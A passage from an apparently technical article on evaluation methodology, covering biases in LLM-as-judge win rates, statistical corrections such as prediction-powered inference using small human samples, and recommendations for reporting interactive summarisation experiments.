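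Suppose system A truly beats a rival on 60% of topics and system B truly beats the same rival on 55%. Judges get 20% of A's wins and 20% of its losses wrong, so A's observed win rate is 56%. B writes longer summaries, and the judges like length. They recognise 90% of B's real wins, but they also award it 40% of the comparisons it should have lost. B's observed rate is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 67.5%, so B appears to be well ahead of A.

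Language models used as judges have similar biases. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected over 94,000 of their choices between human and machine summaries. All but one of the models tested increasingly preferred the machine's summary as the two summaries diverged in wording. If a user's answers steer a summariser towards the user's own wording, such a judge might count the adaptation as a fault.

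Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, studied win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They found that uncorrected judgments by language models could rank the chatbots differently from people's votes.

Researchers often check an LLM judge by measuring how well it agrees with people on a sample, and then treat its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, argues that this check is falsely reassuring. In his simulations, tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a precise judge has little random error to mask a small bias, so in a large sample the bias produces a statistically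 significant difference. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements favour one system.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few people

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a biased judge without inheriting its bias. The cheap judge scores everything, people score a small random sample, and the researcher subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its overall average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimator as

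$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i \;-\; \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat Y_j - Y_j\right)$$

Ŷ is the cheap judge's verdict (1 if the new system wins, 0 if it loses) and Y is the person's. The first sum covers n comparisons with only the cheap judge's verdict, and the second covers m comparisons with both verdicts. If both sets are random samples from the same pool, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the cheap judge is.

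In an invented example, a language model judges 1,000 comparisons and prefers the new system in 66% of them. On another 100 comparisons, the model prefers the new system in 64 and people prefer it in 57. The model overstates the win rate by 7 points there, so the corrected win rate is 66 − 7, or 59%.

The precision depends on how often the two disagree. Say they differ on 15 of the 100 comparisons, with the model too generous 11 times and too harsh 4 times. The variance of the corrected estimate is then

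$$\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{1000} + \frac{0.15 - 0.07^2}{100} \approx 0.0017$$

compared with 0.57 × 0.43/100, or about 0.0025, for the human verdicts alone.

A refinement gives the cheap judge a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_m + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_n - \bar{\hat Y}_m\right)$$

Bars denote averages over the n or m comparisons. With λ = 1 this is the estimator above, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the cheap judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.65.

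| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin | Human verdicts needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's verdicts, uncorrected | 66% | ±3 | – |
| 100 human verdicts alone | 57% | ±10 | 100 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 59% | ±8 | 146 |
| Corrected, best λ | 58% | ±7 | 178 |

The uncorrected result has by far the smallest margin, but that margin ignores the bias and excludes every other estimate in the table. The best correction makes 100 human verdicts worth about 178, a saving of 44%. In general, the variance formula that Chen and colleagues derive implies that, with the best weight, the share of human work saved is

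$$\rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the cheap judge's verdicts and people's. Even with unlimited free verdicts, the saving cannot exceed ρ². This fits Arawjo's rules of thumb, which are that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to help if it is below 0.2.

That standard is hard to meet. If each system wins half of the comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ² reaches 0.4 only when the judge agrees with people 82% of the time. The single GPT-4 prompt in AlpacaFarm agreed with the human majority 65% of the time. Under the same assumptions, that gives a ρ² of 0.09, so the prompt would save at most 9% of the human work. Using it with λ fixed at 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the human verdicts alone.

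Tests on real data also show that correcting a judge's verdicts does not always save human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues used an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the win-rate formula with separate error rates for wins and losses. They calculate that a judge with equal error rates must be right at least 85% of the time for this method to beat a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. None of the seven language models they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, so it might have done better on Chatbot Arena.

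The correction removed bias there. With people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate two methods that differ by a few points.

When a researcher reuses old human labels, Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased even if the new system wins more often than the old one did, as long as the judge's error rates are unchanged. Prediction-powered inference can become biased in that case. But if the judge favors long summaries, the error rates will differ for a system that writes longer ones, and old labels can then bias either method. Collecting some human verdicts on every system in the comparison avoids the problem.

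Very small samples are risky too, because the researcher must estimate the judge's bias from them. Arawjo's software does not report a result with fewer than 15 human labels, and it moderates the weight λ when labels are scarce. He also extends the correction to common tests for comparing ranks, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to measures of search quality.

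ROUGE could replace the language model as the automatic judge, and the correction would remove its average bias, including any due to circularity. However, all these methods treat the human verdict as the truth. If people err at random on 20% of comparisons, the corrected win rate is still closer to 50% than the true rate is. The correction also does not remove a preference for length that people and the judge share. For a personalised summary, the human verdicts have to come from the user it was written for.

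### Reporting an interactive system

These problems and the errors in feedback suggest what researchers should publish so that readers can tell how well an interactive system would work with people.

Results at several error rates are the easiest item to add, since they only take more computer time. A single noisy run tests a method at only one error rate, so it can't show where the method starts to fail. The tests should also include a perfect oracle as a reference point. The kind of error should vary as well as the rate. Lee and colleagues change one fault at a time so that they can tell what caused a drop in performance. They acknowledge that no single fault makes a simulated annotator realistic and suggest combining several.

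Researchers should fit the error model of at least one simulated user to people doing the same task. Otherwise, readers cannot tell which point in the series to expect in practice. Researchers should also publish the error rate on the questions each system asked, because the same simulated user gives more wrong answers to a system that asks about closer pairs.

Gains should be measured from the score without interaction. On DUC'04, the neural version of APRIL scored .373 on ROUGE-1 before the first question, .388 after ten answers from the fitted user, and .492 when it learned from the true utilities. The answers therefore contributed .015 of a possible .119, or 13%. Dividing .388 by .492 gives 79%, but that credits the answers with the score the system had before any interaction. The robot benchmark divides by the best score without subtracting a starting point, which is reasonable for a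 robot that falls over at first but would be misleading for a summariser with a good fixed formula.

Noise can reverse the order of two methods even when both still improve on no interaction, so a claim that one beats the other needs a separate check. The order should hold across the plausible error rates and under a final score that is unrelated to the simulated user's utility. If it changes, researchers should report the error rate at which it does. Each comparison also needs a margin of error. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

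Results should include annotator time alongside the number of questions, because some questions take more work than others. After 100 questions, an APRIL user has read 101 summaries and an SPPI user has read 200, so comparing them at equal query budgets favors SPPI. Annotator time should also include waiting. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, choosing the next pair took less than half a second, but producing the final summary took about 30 seconds with the linear version and two minutes with the neural one. Some users may prefer a slightly worse summary to the longer wait.

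Finally, people like the intended users should answer the questions in a live trial, then compare the resulting summary with one made without interaction, not knowing which used their answers. A further version trained on shuffled answers, like the randomised ratings in the eBay study, would show whether the content of the answers mattered. Researchers should use the win-rate formula to set the size of the trial. If they expect a true win rate of 70% and judges who err 20% of the time, they should plan for about 134 independent judgments, and for more people if each person's judgments tend to go the same way.
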